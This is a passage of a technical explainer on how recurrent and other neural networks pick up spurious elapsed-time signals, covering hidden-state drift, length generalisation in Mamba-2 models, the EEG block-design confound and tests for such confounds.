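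## How does elapsed time get into the hidden state?

A network that relies on elapsed time can get it from the current input or from the hidden state. The growing pushes give only a rough indication of elapsed time, since a push at step 40 may be weak by chance. The hidden state can hold a much better estimate, even when the input has no trend.

### A state that starts in one place and keeps changing

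Suppose the hidden state is zero at the start of every recording and changes at every step. After one step it depends on one input, after two steps on two inputs, and so on. A single entry with a constant gate z shows the effect:

h_t = (1 − z) h_{t-1} + z u_t

Here u_t is the new value that the network computes at step t. Let these values be independent of each other, with the same mean μ and variance σ² at every step. Starting from h_0 = 0, this gives

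mean of h_t = μ (1 − (1 − z)^t)

variance of h_t = σ² · z/(2 − z) · (1 − (1 − z)^(2t))

Both depend on t, although the distribution of the new values does not. Both eventually level off, and from then on the entry carries no more information about time.

The best clock of this kind has a constant new value, such as u_t = 1, which a network can produce from its biases, the learned constants that its units add to their inputs. The entry then equals 1 − (1 − z)^t. With z = 0.01, it rises almost in a straight line from 0 to 0.39 over fifty steps, so a linear output layer can recover the step number with a single weight. With z = 0.5, it reaches 97% of its final value by the fifth step and barely changes afterwards, which makes it nearly useless as a clock for later steps.

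Random inputs can also be used to track elapsed time. For example, the entry can average the size of one component of a full-sized push, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at every step. With z = 0.01, the entry's mean is 0.048 at step 10 and 0.197 at step 50. Its random spread is about as large as the mean's growth over two steps at step 10, and over five steps at step 50. The entry therefore gives the time to within a few steps, although no single push contains any information about it.

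This argument holds only if the starting state differs from the states the network settles into later. If every recording began with a state drawn from the long-run distribution, the distribution of states would be the same at every step. In the robot experiment, the starting state depended on the first input, but training could still give some entries the same starting value in every recording. The first push was also almost zero in all the training recordings, so the starting state could depend on little except the positions. Gumbsch and colleagues tried a zero starting state only in another task, predicting a billiard ball's path, where it made every network less accurate.

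### The leak through a sigmoid gate

A GRU or LSTM has gates that could in principle protect an entry from change. These gates use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is a weighted sum of the input and the previous state. As Gumbsch and colleagues point out, the sigmoid reaches zero only when s goes to minus infinity. Some of the old value therefore leaks away at every step, and something new takes its place. With a constant gate g, the share replaced after n steps is 1 − (1 − g)^n:

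| Gate | Required s | Share replaced after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 39% |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 4.9% |
| 0.0001 | −9.2 | 0.5% |

Even a nearly closed gate, with a value of 0.01, replaces about 39% of the old value over one robot recording. Training can reduce this leak by pushing s lower, but s must then stay low at every step and for every input, except when the agent reaches the computer and the gate needs to open.

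These networks probably keep changing their states mainly because they have to predict how far the agent moves, rather than because of the leak. In a GRU, the output is the hidden state itself, so a push can affect the prediction only by changing the state. If the state stayed constant, the GRU would predict the same movement for every push. An LSTM multiplies its cell by a gate that depends on the input, so if the cell stayed constant, the input could only rescale a fixed pattern. Both networks therefore have to write information about each push into their states, even at steps when nothing hidden has changed.

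### Does the state hold time, or recent pushes?

This could have caused the failure in the robot experiment in two ways. The hidden state may encode elapsed time itself, in which case the network might, for example, respond at step 5 as if the pushes were weak. Or the state may hold recent pushes, which were stronger in the generalisation set and so would have made the state unfamiliar.

Gumbsch and colleagues favour the second explanation. As evidence, they plot the hidden states of two trained copies of each network in two example recordings. In one recording, the agent never reaches the computer. Nothing hidden changes, and the current input contains everything needed to predict the next step. The GRU and LSTM states still drift throughout the recording, while GateL0RD's stay constant. In the other, the agent gains control, and the GRU and LSTM states change strongly around that moment,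 on top of the drift.

The plots show that these networks store more than they need to, but not what the drift contains. A state that counts steps would drift too. These networks also have to record each push in their states to predict movement, so some drift was unavoidable.

The longer the network keeps the pushes, the more unfamiliar they would make the state. For an entry that averages one component of the pushes, with their direction, the values at step 10 are spread about seven times as widely in the generalisation set as in the training recordings. If the gate is 0.1, the entry mostly reflects the last few pushes, and by step 50 the spread in training is 92% of that in the generalisation set. Training then covers nearly the whole range of the entry, but only late in the recordings. If the gate is 0.01, the spread in training is still only 65% of that in the generalisation set at step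 50, and some values in the generalisation set never occur in training at any step.

A network that keeps old inputs for longer would then enter more unfamiliar states. This might be why the LSTM, which is good at keeping information, had a larger error on the generalisation set than the Elman network, which recomputes its whole state at each step. But nobody measured how long either network kept old inputs.

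The two explanations also overlap, because a network that stores recent pushes could misjudge the time by relying on them. In the training recordings, the average size of recent pushes is a good measure of elapsed time, better than the size of any single push, and the output layer could learn to use it that way. When the pushes are full-sized from the start, the state at step 5 would then resemble the state at step 45, and the network might predict that the robot is moving before the agent has reached the computer.

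Finding that the state predicts the step number would therefore not show which explanation is right. Deciding between them would require changing the state directly, for example by replacing the part that holds recent pushes with values from a recording with weak pushes, and seeing whether the error falls. Gumbsch and colleagues did not run such a test, so neither explanation has direct experimental support.

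### Reading elapsed time from trained networks

Other studies have shown more directly that recurrent networks can keep track of time without a clock input. Bi and Zhou (2020), in *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, trained networks of 256 units to reproduce the interval between two pulses. After the first pulse, the hidden state followed almost the same path in every trial, whatever the interval. Its position on this path when the second pulse arrived therefore indicated how much time had passed.

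That task required the network to measure time. Bi and Zhou also trained networks on tasks that did not require timing, such as remembering a location during a delay and then reporting it. They measured how much of the variation in the units' activity depended on time alone, and found a weaker time signal in these tasks too. The signal was stronger when the delay was fixed than when it varied. A fixed delay lets the network prepare for what comes next, as the gripper's contact at the fifth step does in the grasping experiment.

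The time signal also grew for reasons unrelated to the timing of events. Time explained more of the variation when the network's inputs for different locations were similar, and when the network had also learned a task that did require timing. So a network may have a strong time signal that it acquired for another purpose.

A signal for elapsed time in the hidden state need not affect the output. In networks that had to remember both a time and a location, Bi and Zhou found that the main direction in which the state varied with time was nearly at right angles to the main direction in which it varied with location. An output layer can then decode location with almost no interference from elapsed time. Elapsed time may therefore be decodable from a hidden state even if the network doesn't use it.

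DelMastro, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs*, studied networks that had to use elapsed time. Their Elman networks received random sequences of two symbols and had to output one of two states. One symbol always led to the second state. The other led to the first state during the first half of each ten-step "day" and to the second state during the second half. The symbols did not indicate the time of day, so the networks had to count steps from their starting state, which was the same for every sequence.

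After training, the hidden states formed two rings, one for each possible previous symbol, and a state's position on its ring gave the time of day. Such a ring can track time indefinitely, unlike an entry that slowly levels off. In a second task, the correct output depended on whether enough steps had passed since the last symbol, and a linear classifier could read this from the state.

On average, the networks' accuracy on the time-dependent symbol stayed close to guessing for at least the first half of training, then rose quickly from below 65% to above 90%. Early in training, the hidden state always spiralled in towards a fixed point, so it lost the information about when the sequence had begun. The rapid improvement came at about the time the fixed point became unstable and the state began to circle it instead. GRUs and LSTMs went through the same phases.

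Late learning of this kind could help explain why the GRU's and LSTM's errors on the robot's generalisation set rose during training. But the comparison is loose, because the growing pushes make time much easier to track than random symbols do, and time was actually part of the rule in DelMastro and colleagues' task.

### Models that run past their training length

The best-developed research on hidden states that change with time concerns language models. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied Mamba-2, gated linear attention and similar recurrent networks, which read text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their hidden state follows the rule

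h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t

where A_t controls how much of the old state remains and B_t how the new token enters. Written out from the beginning, the state is a sum with one term for each token so far, and each term shrinks as later tokens arrive. There is also a term for the starting state, but this is normally zero. The sum therefore changes with the number of tokens until the shrinking of old terms balances the arrival of new ones. If the old terms shrink slowly, that may not happen within the length of the training texts.

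The Mamba-2 models were trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, and the gated linear attention models on texts of 512. Beyond these lengths their predictions often got much worse, although their design doesn't limit how long they can run. Larger models needed longer training texts to avoid the problem. More training also made the problem worse. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters, trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, failed on longer texts only after it had been trained on more than 7.5 times the amount of text usually recommended for its size.

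In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the spread of the values in the hidden state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that, late in a long text, the model reaches states it never reached in training. Their unexplored states hypothesis is that recurrent models fail on long sequences when training has covered only some of the states they would reach if they kept running. With enough training, a model overfits to the states it has reached.

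They also introduced a measure called Effective Remembrance. It compares the model's prediction after a whole text with its prediction after the same text without the first t tokens. If q(v) is the probability that the model gives to v as the next token, the measure is

EffRem_T(t) = ½ Σ_v |q(v | x_0, …, x_T) − q(v | x_t, …, x_T)|

A value of 0 means that removing the early tokens makes no difference, and 1 is the largest possible difference. In a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, removing them made a large difference when the text was four times the training length, even though removing a few words thousands of tokens back should hardly matter in ordinary text.

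Buitrago Ruiz and Gu take this to mean that the model depends too much on the first tokens. However, removing the first t tokens also makes the network start t steps later, so the measure mixes the effect of what those tokens were with the effect of how many steps the network has run.

The strongest evidence for the hypothesis comes from changing the starting state. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained existing Mamba-2 models for another 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with four kinds of starting state:

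| Starting state in the extra training | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of a fixed size | slightly better | still fails | still fails |
| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | much better | much better | still fails |
| Final state from an unrelated text (state passing) | works to 32,000 tokens | works | works |
| Final state from the previous part of the same text | works to 32,000 tokens | works | works |

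The models did better when their starting states were closer to those they actually reach. Noise with the right mean and variance was not enough for the largest model, probably because it lacked the dependencies between the entries of a real state. State passing did about as well as continuing the same text, so to learn to handle long texts, the models needed training that started from the states such texts produce, but they did not need to train on the long texts themselves.

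After 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens could handle 128,000. A model could achieve this by ignoring everything except the last 2,000 tokens, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also tested tasks that need a longer memory. State passing improved the answers to questions about long texts. In a simpler test, a 780-million-parameter model fine-tuned with the matched noise always found a five-digit number hidden among 256,000 tokens.

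State passing also kept the state's spread from growing much after position 2,048 and reduced the influence of distant tokens, but it made the state larger at almost every position. Problems therefore arise when the state's distribution keeps changing beyond the training length, not simply because the state is large.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain the same failure differently in *Stuffed Mamba*. They argue that the models' hidden states are large enough to store almost everything in a text of the training length, so the models never learn to forget, and on longer texts the stored tokens interfere with each other. In one layer of a Mamba-2 model, three of the first eight groups of state entries still kept more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens.

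Chen and colleagues then made the models forget more, without any training. One method multiplied the share of the old state that remains at each step by 0.9999 and reduced the contribution of each new token by a quarter. Over 8,000 steps, the factor of 0.9999 alone cuts an old token's contribution by more than half. This reduced the failure on long texts but made performance on short ones somewhat worse.

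In another test, they gave a model a text of only line breaks. Its input was the same at every step, so only the number of steps could change its state. The mean and variance of some parts of the state changed sharply once the text was longer than those in training.

Both studies find that too much training on short texts is harmful, and both attribute the harm to a lack of variety in the states that occur during training. Chen and colleagues find that the model learns to forget only when the training texts exceed a certain length, which grows in proportion to the size of the state. But Buitrago Ruiz and Gu find that longer texts are sufficient but not necessary, since a realistic starting state has the same effect. The explanations may well be compatible. After state passing, distant tokens matter less and the state stops changing, as expected if the extra training had taught the model to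 forget.

Failure on longer sequences is related to the robot failure but distinct from it. The networks in the robot experiment were trained on all fifty step numbers, but not on strong pushes at early steps. In the language experiments, the text at position 8,000 is much like the text at position 800, but the position itself is new. Both failures can produce unfamiliar hidden states, but fixing one in a model could leave the other in place.

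State passing would also be hard to apply to the robot. The final state of one recording may encode that the agent controls the robot, which would usually be false at the start of another. Continuing the same recording would avoid this problem, but the pushes would still track the time since the recording began unless they restarted at a low strength partway through.

### Is recurrence to blame?

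A transformer uses attention to combine information from all the positions it has read, in a fixed number of layers, instead of updating a hidden state from one step to the next. If carrying a state were the root cause of the problem, transformers should be less prone to it.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite in tasks where the true state changes by simple rules. One task was parity, in which the network reads zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Transformers learned this almost perfectly on sequences of 100 symbols in which ones and zeros were equally common, but their accuracy fell when the proportion of ones changed or the sequences became longer. LSTMs remained perfectly accurate in both tests.

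Liu and colleagues think that the transformers count all the ones and then work out whether the total is odd or even. This works only for totals that were common enough in training. An LSTM can switch between odd and even each time it reads a one, without needing the total. A network that counted steps in the robot task would have the transformers' weakness. The count is not part of the true state, and predictions based on it are reliable only where the training data covered it well.

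Transformers usually also receive each token's position as part of their input, which acts as a clock. In some tests, Liu and colleagues randomly shifted the positions during training so that training included every position number the transformers would need later. This improved accuracy on longer sequences but did not make it perfect.

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) show in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* that position numbers, which act as a clock, can make a network much worse on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Their network is a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, so its recurrence runs over rounds of processing and not over time steps. It had to track five coloured balls through a series of swaps. After training on 2 to 10 swaps, it was always right on new series of the same length, with or without position numbers. On 11 to 19 swaps,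 it was right 90.6% of the time without them and 18.0% with them, while an ordinary transformer without position numbers was right 28.1% of the time. Recurrence was little help on 40 to 80 swaps, where all the networks failed almost every time.

Networks that mix recurrent and attention layers can lose the advantage of recurrence. In *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids*, Phan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) trained networks to add up numbers and report the last digit of the sum. An LSTM trained on sequences of up to 25 numbers still had perfect accuracy at 100. Adding attention layers, in any of five arrangements, reduced accuracy at 40 numbers to between 8% and 13%, about the same as guessing (10%). The LSTM in these networks could have solved the task alone, but the networks learned a solution that relied on the attention layers and worked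 only at lengths seen in training.

Phan and colleagues largely fixed this by training the LSTM part first and switching the attention layers on later. In a harder task that also required looking up a stored item, the mixed networks then answered more than 90% of questions correctly on sequences three times as long as those in training. The attention layers were worth keeping because the LSTM alone was poor at such look-ups.

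Mixed networks sometimes do better. In *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026), networks that combined attention with Mamba layers outperformed either kind of network alone on sequences longer than the 20 to 50 items used in training. *Priming* (2026) avoids long runs by splitting a long text into pieces of the training length, having a mixed network process each piece from a fresh start, and merging the resulting memories.

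These comparisons vary the length of the sequences or the mix of symbols, and none includes an input that tracks elapsed time, so they can't show whether a transformer would have done better than an LSTM on the robot recordings. A transformer with position numbers would not have to learn to track elapsed time from the pushes, because the position numbers would already provide it.

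## Has this happened with real recordings?

The best-documented real case comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. An LSTM appeared to identify the kind of picture a person was looking at, using less than half a second of EEG, but later experiments indicated that it had mostly learned to recognise which part of the session the signal came from. This evidence is independent of the robot study by Gumbsch and colleagues. An important difference is that the EEG signal itself indicates the time, so the network doesn't need its hidden state to keep track of it.

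### Forty kinds of picture, one block each

Spampinato and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*, showed six people 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 classes such as pandas, pizzas and grand pianos. They used a block design, so all 50 pictures of a class appeared in a row, for half a second each, followed by ten seconds of blank screen before the next class. A cap with 128 electrodes measured the voltage 1,000 times a second.

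The LSTM predicted each picture's class from 440 milliseconds of signal. It was right for 82.9% of the test data, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. The best earlier result that Spampinato and colleagues cited was 29%, with only 12 classes.

About 80% of the pictures in each block went into the training set. If they were chosen at random, each test picture had a 1 − 0.2² = 96% chance of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set, so nearly every test response came half a second before or after a training response with the same label.

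This is a problem because EEG also changes slowly for reasons unrelated to the pictures, such as shifts in the electrical potential of the skin. A simple model shows how such drift can identify a block. Suppose that the voltage at each of C electrodes follows a random walk whose variance grows by d² per second, and that every measurement adds fresh noise with variance s². The expected squared difference between two measurements τ seconds apart, summed over the electrodes, is then

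C (d²τ + 2s²).

Two random moments in the same 25-second block are 8.3 seconds apart on average, and two moments in neighbouring blocks are 35 seconds apart. The drift therefore contributes about four times as much to the difference between neighbouring blocks as to the difference within a block. Noise can hide this at a single electrode, but it matters less when a classifier combines many of them. (Real electrodes drift partly together, so 128 of them are worth fewer than 128 independent ones.)

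The drift in this model has no trend, so the voltage indicates the time only within a recording from which the network has labelled examples of every block. An input that has no trend but is correlated with its own past can therefore work as a clock when the training and test data come from the same recording.

### What the LSTM recognised

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, reanalysed the published recordings. The original LSTM now reached 93.7%, a linear support vector machine 94.0%, and a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along the signal, 97.4%. They then gave the LSTM only one millisecond of signal, taken from a random moment while the picture was on the screen, and it still reached 92.9%. One millisecond cannot show how a response to a picture develops, so the accuracy must have come from something that lasted much longer.

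The most obvious candidate was slow drift. Spampinato and colleagues had reported filtering it out, but they later told Li and colleagues by email that they had not. *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, the published version of the critique by Li, Johansen and colleagues, reports that removing everything below 14 cycles per second (Hz) from the original recordings cut the LSTM's accuracy from 93% to 32%. Slow drift had supplied most of the accuracy, but the recordings still contained something else the LSTM could use.

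They also repeated the experiment with six new people, using the same pictures both in blocks and in random order. *Confounds in the Data* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2022) gives the LSTM's results for each person. The ranges in the table cover all people and runs, and filtering means keeping roughly the frequencies from 14 to 71 Hz.

| Recordings and test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
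| Original recordings, original splits | 94.7% | – |
| Original recordings, tested on a person left out of training | 2.7% | – |
| New block design, tested within the same run | 64–92% | 6–36% |
| Random order, true classes as labels | 0.9–2.0% | 2.1–2.9% |
| Random order, block numbers as labels | 70–95% | 6–45% |
| Trained on one block run, tested on another with the same class order | 3–38% | 2–4% |
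| The same with a different class order (one person) | 3–4% | 2–3% |

The two rows on random order are the most informative because they use the same recordings with different labels. Each block contained pictures of many classes. The first test labeled each response with the class of its picture, and the second labeled it with the number of its block. Without filtering, the LSTM identified the block at least 70% of the time and the class no more than 2% of the time. The signal therefore contained much information about when it was recorded, but the LSTM extracted nothing useful from it about the picture.

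The drop to 2.7% for people left out of training is weaker evidence. Brains and the fit of the cap vary from person to person, so a network that had learned one group's genuine responses to pandas might also fail on someone new.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern with film clips of 12 activities. They also examined a second claim by Spampinato and colleagues, who had built an image classifier from the LSTM's internal codes for the pictures. Random codes worked equally well or better. Li and colleagues judged that a significant fraction of 122 recent papers on classifying EEG had the same kind of problem.

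### Why class order points to elapsed time

In the tests within a single run, the LSTM could have relied on any peculiarity of a block, whether or not it was related to the time since the start. The tests between runs separate reliance on elapsed time from reliance on other peculiarities. Five of the new participants went through the block design twice with the classes in the same order, and one of them did it a third time in a different order.

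The cleanest comparison comes from the person who did all three runs. Without filtering, the LSTM's accuracy within a run was between 70% and 92%. When it was trained on one run and tested on another, its accuracy was 27.9% if the order was the same, and 2.9% and 3.7% in the two possible comparisons where the order differed.

A network that does well on a second recording only when the pictures come in the same order must be using something that recurs at the same point in each run. If it recognised the pictures, their order would not matter, and if it had learned only chance features of one recording, like the random walk above, it would fail on a second recording whatever the order. If the signal ten minutes into one run resembles the signal ten minutes into another, and the same class is on the screen both times, the network can tell the class from the time since the start. Growing tiredness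 or gradual changes at the electrodes could make the signals similar, but the experiments did not identify the cause.

In the 2021 paper *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues conclude that the EEG signal "encodes a clock". They describe how Cudlenco and colleagues tried to avoid the original problem by training on one session and testing on another. But the classes came in the same order in both sessions, so the time since the start could still reveal the class.

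The evidence for this second kind of clock is weaker than the evidence for the first. Its strength varied greatly between people. With the same order, one person's accuracy was 37.7% and another's was 3.3%, which is not reliably above chance. Only one person provided runs with different orders. Repeating the order also means each class follows the same class as before, so lingering effects of the previous block might have raised accuracy. After filtering, accuracy between runs was close to chance even with the same order.

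These tests are still the closest match to the test set and generalisation set in the robot experiment. The LSTM was trained on data in which class and time coincided, then tested on data from the same person and the same pictures without that link.

### The reply from the original team

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) accept that slow drift inflated the original result, but argue that a substantial part of it remains after proper filtering. Using only frequencies from 55 to 95 Hz, the LSTM reached 21.8% accuracy, and their newer convolutional network, EEG-ChannelNet, reached 48.8%.

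Palazzo and colleagues ran their most direct test on the signal recorded during the ten seconds of blank screen between blocks. If a network classifies signals by when they were recorded, it should assign that signal to the class shown just before or just after it. Two of the 40 classes count as correct, so chance is 5%. Four networks trained on the filtered responses to the pictures scored between 3.8% and 9.1%, and the researchers concluded that temporal correlation plays a negligible part.

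Palazzo and colleagues also made their own recordings with pictures in random order. With block numbers as labels, four networks reached accuracies of 5.1% to 11.4% on filtered data from all six people together. They compare these figures with a chance level of 2.5%, but each person saw 1,000 pictures in 20 blocks of 50, so chance should presumably be 5%. This correction favours their argument because it puts the results closer to chance.

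They attribute Li and colleagues' much higher figures to poor recording conditions. Spampinato and colleagues had divided each person's recording into four sessions of 350 seconds, with rests between them. Each recording by Li and colleagues lasted more than 23 minutes, with no reported breaks and no eye-tracking to check that people were looking. Bored participants might respond weakly to the pictures, leaving drift as the strongest signal. Li and colleagues also trained a separate network for each person. Drift differs from person to person, so a network trained on everyone's data may be less able to exploit it.

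The blank-screen test has two weaknesses. It used only filtered signals, so it can't support the original 82.9% result. The networks were also trained only on signals from people looking at pictures, so they might have failed on a blank screen because the signal was unfamiliar, even if they relied on the block whenever a picture was present.

Palazzo and colleagues' own data also contain information about elapsed time. When they trained Li and colleagues' convolutional network separately for each person, it identified the block from filtered signals 19.6% of the time, about four times the corrected chance level.

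The best evidence in the reply is that EEG-ChannelNet identified true classes in the block design more accurately than block numbers in the randomised one, scoring 40.5% and 15.8% respectively with frequencies from 14 to 70 Hz and everyone's data combined. If only time mattered, the two scores should be closer. But they come from different recordings, and the block-design recording included rests. Each of its four sessions contained ten classes, so a network that recognised only the session could guess the class correctly 10% of the time, rather than 2.5%. Differences between sessions could therefore explain some of the gap.

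The 2021 experiment by Ahmed and colleagues is relevant to the complaint about tired participants. One man viewed 40,000 pictures in random order over ten sessions, with breaks. Each picture stayed on the screen for two seconds, with a one-second pause before the next. In all 100 runs, the averaged signal showed a clear response when pictures appeared, so he was evidently watching. The LSTM scored 2.2% and EEG-ChannelNet 2.5%. The best of the eight methods, a small convolutional network called EEGNet, scored 7.0%, so the recordings contained some information about the class, but very little compared with the original claim.

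This doesn't fully answer the complaint. Ahmed and colleagues chose the slower pace because their participant found the original pace tedious and hard to follow in a pilot run. Their runs still lasted 20 minutes, while Palazzo and colleagues recommend five to seven. Better conditions might produce stronger responses, but weak responses in one laboratory's recordings would not show that the accuracy on the original recordings came from the pictures.

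### Recordings from watermelons

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, put EEG caps on ten watermelons and recorded each one for more than an hour, so the signals contained no brain activity. They cut the recordings into 40 blocks of 50 half-second samples, with ten-second gaps between blocks, and gave each block a class label, as in an experiment where people look at pictures.

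A simple convolutional network identified the correct class 88.8% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. The same procedure was 69.8% accurate on EEG from ten people who were listening to speech and had seen none of the pictures. Xu and colleagues also trained an image generator on the watermelon signals. In a 50-class test, its pictures were recognisable as the correct class 26.8% of the time, against 2% by chance.

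They also tested the network on blocks left out of training. When they left out six blocks at random, it assigned 79% of the samples from those blocks to a class adjacent in time. When they left out the first six, it assigned 70% of the samples to the seventh, the nearest block left in training. The network had therefore learned something about the order of the blocks. The same may have happened in *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026), where a decoder tended to confuse neighbouring letters of the alphabet.

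In another test, Xu and colleagues arranged the watermelon recordings like an emotion-recognition experiment, with four classes that each covered several blocks. Accuracy was 88.7% when they used data from every block for both training and testing. It fell to 24.7%, about the same as guessing, when they tested on whole blocks kept out of training.

The watermelon recordings show that such high accuracy need not reflect brain activity, though human recordings may still contain some information about the pictures as well. They demonstrate only the first kind of clock, which works within a single recording, because Xu and colleagues did not test whether the signal changes over time in a similar way in every watermelon.

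Xu and colleagues could still identify the block from every frequency band they tried, which directly contradicts Palazzo and colleagues on filtering. Earlier research on people at rest had found that the strength of some brain rhythms remains correlated over several hundred seconds. These rhythms have the same frequencies as the responses to pictures, so a filter can't remove the rhythms and keep the responses.

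### Newer analyses of the original recordings

The two groups continued their exchange with another comment in 2023 and another rebuttal in 2024. Meanwhile, people kept using the original recordings. The most thorough recent analysis comes from a team that also proposes a new network for these recordings.

*NeuroStream* (Abdelmagid, Yusuf and colleagues, 2026) turns the EEG into a kind of video of activity across the scalp and classifies it with a convolutional network. This network reached 71.25% on filtered data with an ordinary split, the highest of the 16 models trained. On the same data, a one-layer LSTM reached 25.7% and a four-layer LSTM reached 42.4%.

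Each person in the original experiment saw each class in only one block. Class and block are therefore the same variable within one person's data, and no filter or network can separate them. The only way to try is to compare people. For each class, Abdelmagid and colleagues left one person's block out of training and kept the other five people's blocks in. Their network's accuracy fell below 1% on the blocks left out.

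A network that recognises the person should score below chance. Its training data has no recordings of that person seeing the tested class, so it learns to rule out the right answer. The test therefore shows that the network depends strongly on individual people and their recordings, but it could miss a weak response that everyone shares.

A second test avoids this difficulty by using broader labels, which Fares had proposed in 2025. The ten labels describe features such as a picture's theme or dominant colour, and each covers several of the original classes. When all the original classes appeared in both training and test data, the new network scored 54.0% on filtered data and an LSTM scored 31.8%. When Abdelmagid and colleagues kept eight original classes and their blocks out of training, the scores fell to 22.0% and 20.3%. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 22.9%.

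The labels cover only about a fifth of the original data, so a small real effect could have gone unnoticed. Themes are also harder to recognise in new kinds of object than in familiar ones. Even so, the collapse occurred with filtered signals, which seriously weakens the claim that filtering makes the original recordings safe to use.

The high accuracy in a third test is a reason to doubt the result. Abdelmagid and colleagues trained their network on 36 classes, then used its internal features to tell the other four apart with 99% accuracy. But the features formed a separate cluster for each person within each class, and samples from the same block could appear in both the training and test data. Watermelon samples from blocks left out of training also formed separate clusters, so such clusters don't show that the network has learned anything about seeing.

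Abdelmagid and colleagues still regard the block design as partly legitimate. Someone who sees 50 pandas in a row comes to expect pandas, and that expectation is related to the class even if it isn't a response to any one picture. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the original recordings how much of the accuracy comes from expectation and how much from the passage of time.

### What the case says about recurrence

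The LSTM in these experiments could not have counted the time since the session began. A full recording of 40 blocks took about 1,400 seconds, but the LSTM read each picture's 440 measurements as a separate sequence, so its hidden state covered less than half a second. Anything it learned about the time of recording had to come from the signal in that period, and a single measurement was almost as good as all 440.

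Support vector machines and convolutional networks, which are not recurrent, also exploited signals that tracked elapsed time, sometimes more effectively than recurrent networks. In the randomised recordings of Ahmed and colleagues, the LSTM identified between 6% and 45% of the blocks after filtering, and a convolutional network identified between 19% and 84%.

The EEG case therefore supports only part of the explanation for the robot results. Real recordings can contain a strong spurious link with elapsed time, networks will use it, and an ordinary test set won't reveal this. But the case doesn't show that recurrent networks are especially vulnerable, or that a hidden state that changes at every step is to blame. Gates that keep the hidden state constant would probably have helped little, because each new measurement already indicates the time. An LSTM that read a whole session as one sequence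 could also have kept its own count of elapsed time, but these experiments did not include one.

### A game with a clock on the screen

The clock was even easier to read in a study of video-game agents. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarded them for moving forward, and tested them on 11 other levels. The game displays a timer and scoreboard in the top left corner. Maps of the parts of the image that influenced the agents' decisions highlighted this corner, along with background objects such as clouds.

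The levels are deterministic, so the same actions at the same times produce the same result. An agent can therefore learn when to jump by watching the clock instead of the obstacles. To test the limits of this, Song and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It still reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, the reward at which they also stopped training the ordinary agents.

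They then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of agent and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. These gains of 8% and 11% were two to three times the standard deviation between runs. The timer evidently did some harm, though covering it left plenty of room for improvement. The clouds could still reveal progress through a level, because they move backwards as Sonic runs forwards. The rectangle also hid the score as well as the time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

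These agents were almost certainly not recurrent. Song and colleagues took the two designs from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), where both are convolutional networks. Cobbe and colleagues added an LSTM only in two other games, which required the agent to remember where it had been. Song and colleagues say they left recurrent parts out of their experiments with another game, CoinRun, but do not say so explicitly for *Sonic*. In their conclusion, they name recurrent networks with memory as a useful extension of their results.

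## How can you tell that a network relies on elapsed time?

Ordinary test data can't show that a network relies on elapsed time, but other checks can. The quickest take minutes and need only the data. They show whether the data contain a link with time, but not whether a network has used it. To find out what a particular network does, you need new recordings or changes to its hidden state.

### Plotting the data and predicting from time alone

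The simplest check is to plot the average of each input and label over many recordings against the step number. A trend or a jump at the same step is a warning, but averaging can hide it. In the robot recordings, each component of a push is as likely to be negative as positive, so its average is zero at every step. The trend appears only in the size of the pushes, so the plot should also show each input's spread.

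A single long recording is poor evidence, because anything that drifts can seem to follow time. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, simulated pairs of unrelated drifting series and measured their distance correlation, which also detects non-linear links. It averaged about 0.5, whether the series had 50 steps or 5,000. The usual safeguard is to shuffle the time order of one series and see whether the correlation disappears, but Zhu and Xie proved that this test almost always finds a link between unrelated drifting series if they are long enough. Averaging over separate recordings is safer, since unrelated drifts tend to cancel.

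The next check is to train a simple model on the time alone and see how well it predicts the label. Kang (2026), in *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session*, did this with photographs of diseased crops that came with sensor readings. On one data set, a model that received only the date and time scored 0.9095, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.9037 for a published model that used both photographs and readings. In the other data set, date and time predicted the disease about as well as or better than soil chemistry in all seven crops compared.

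Kang used the calendar date, but the test also works with a step number. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for models that predict brain activity, includes a version of the test that also detects drift without a trend. Its features encode only how close two moments i and j are, with similarity e^(−|i−j|/ℓ), where ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades.

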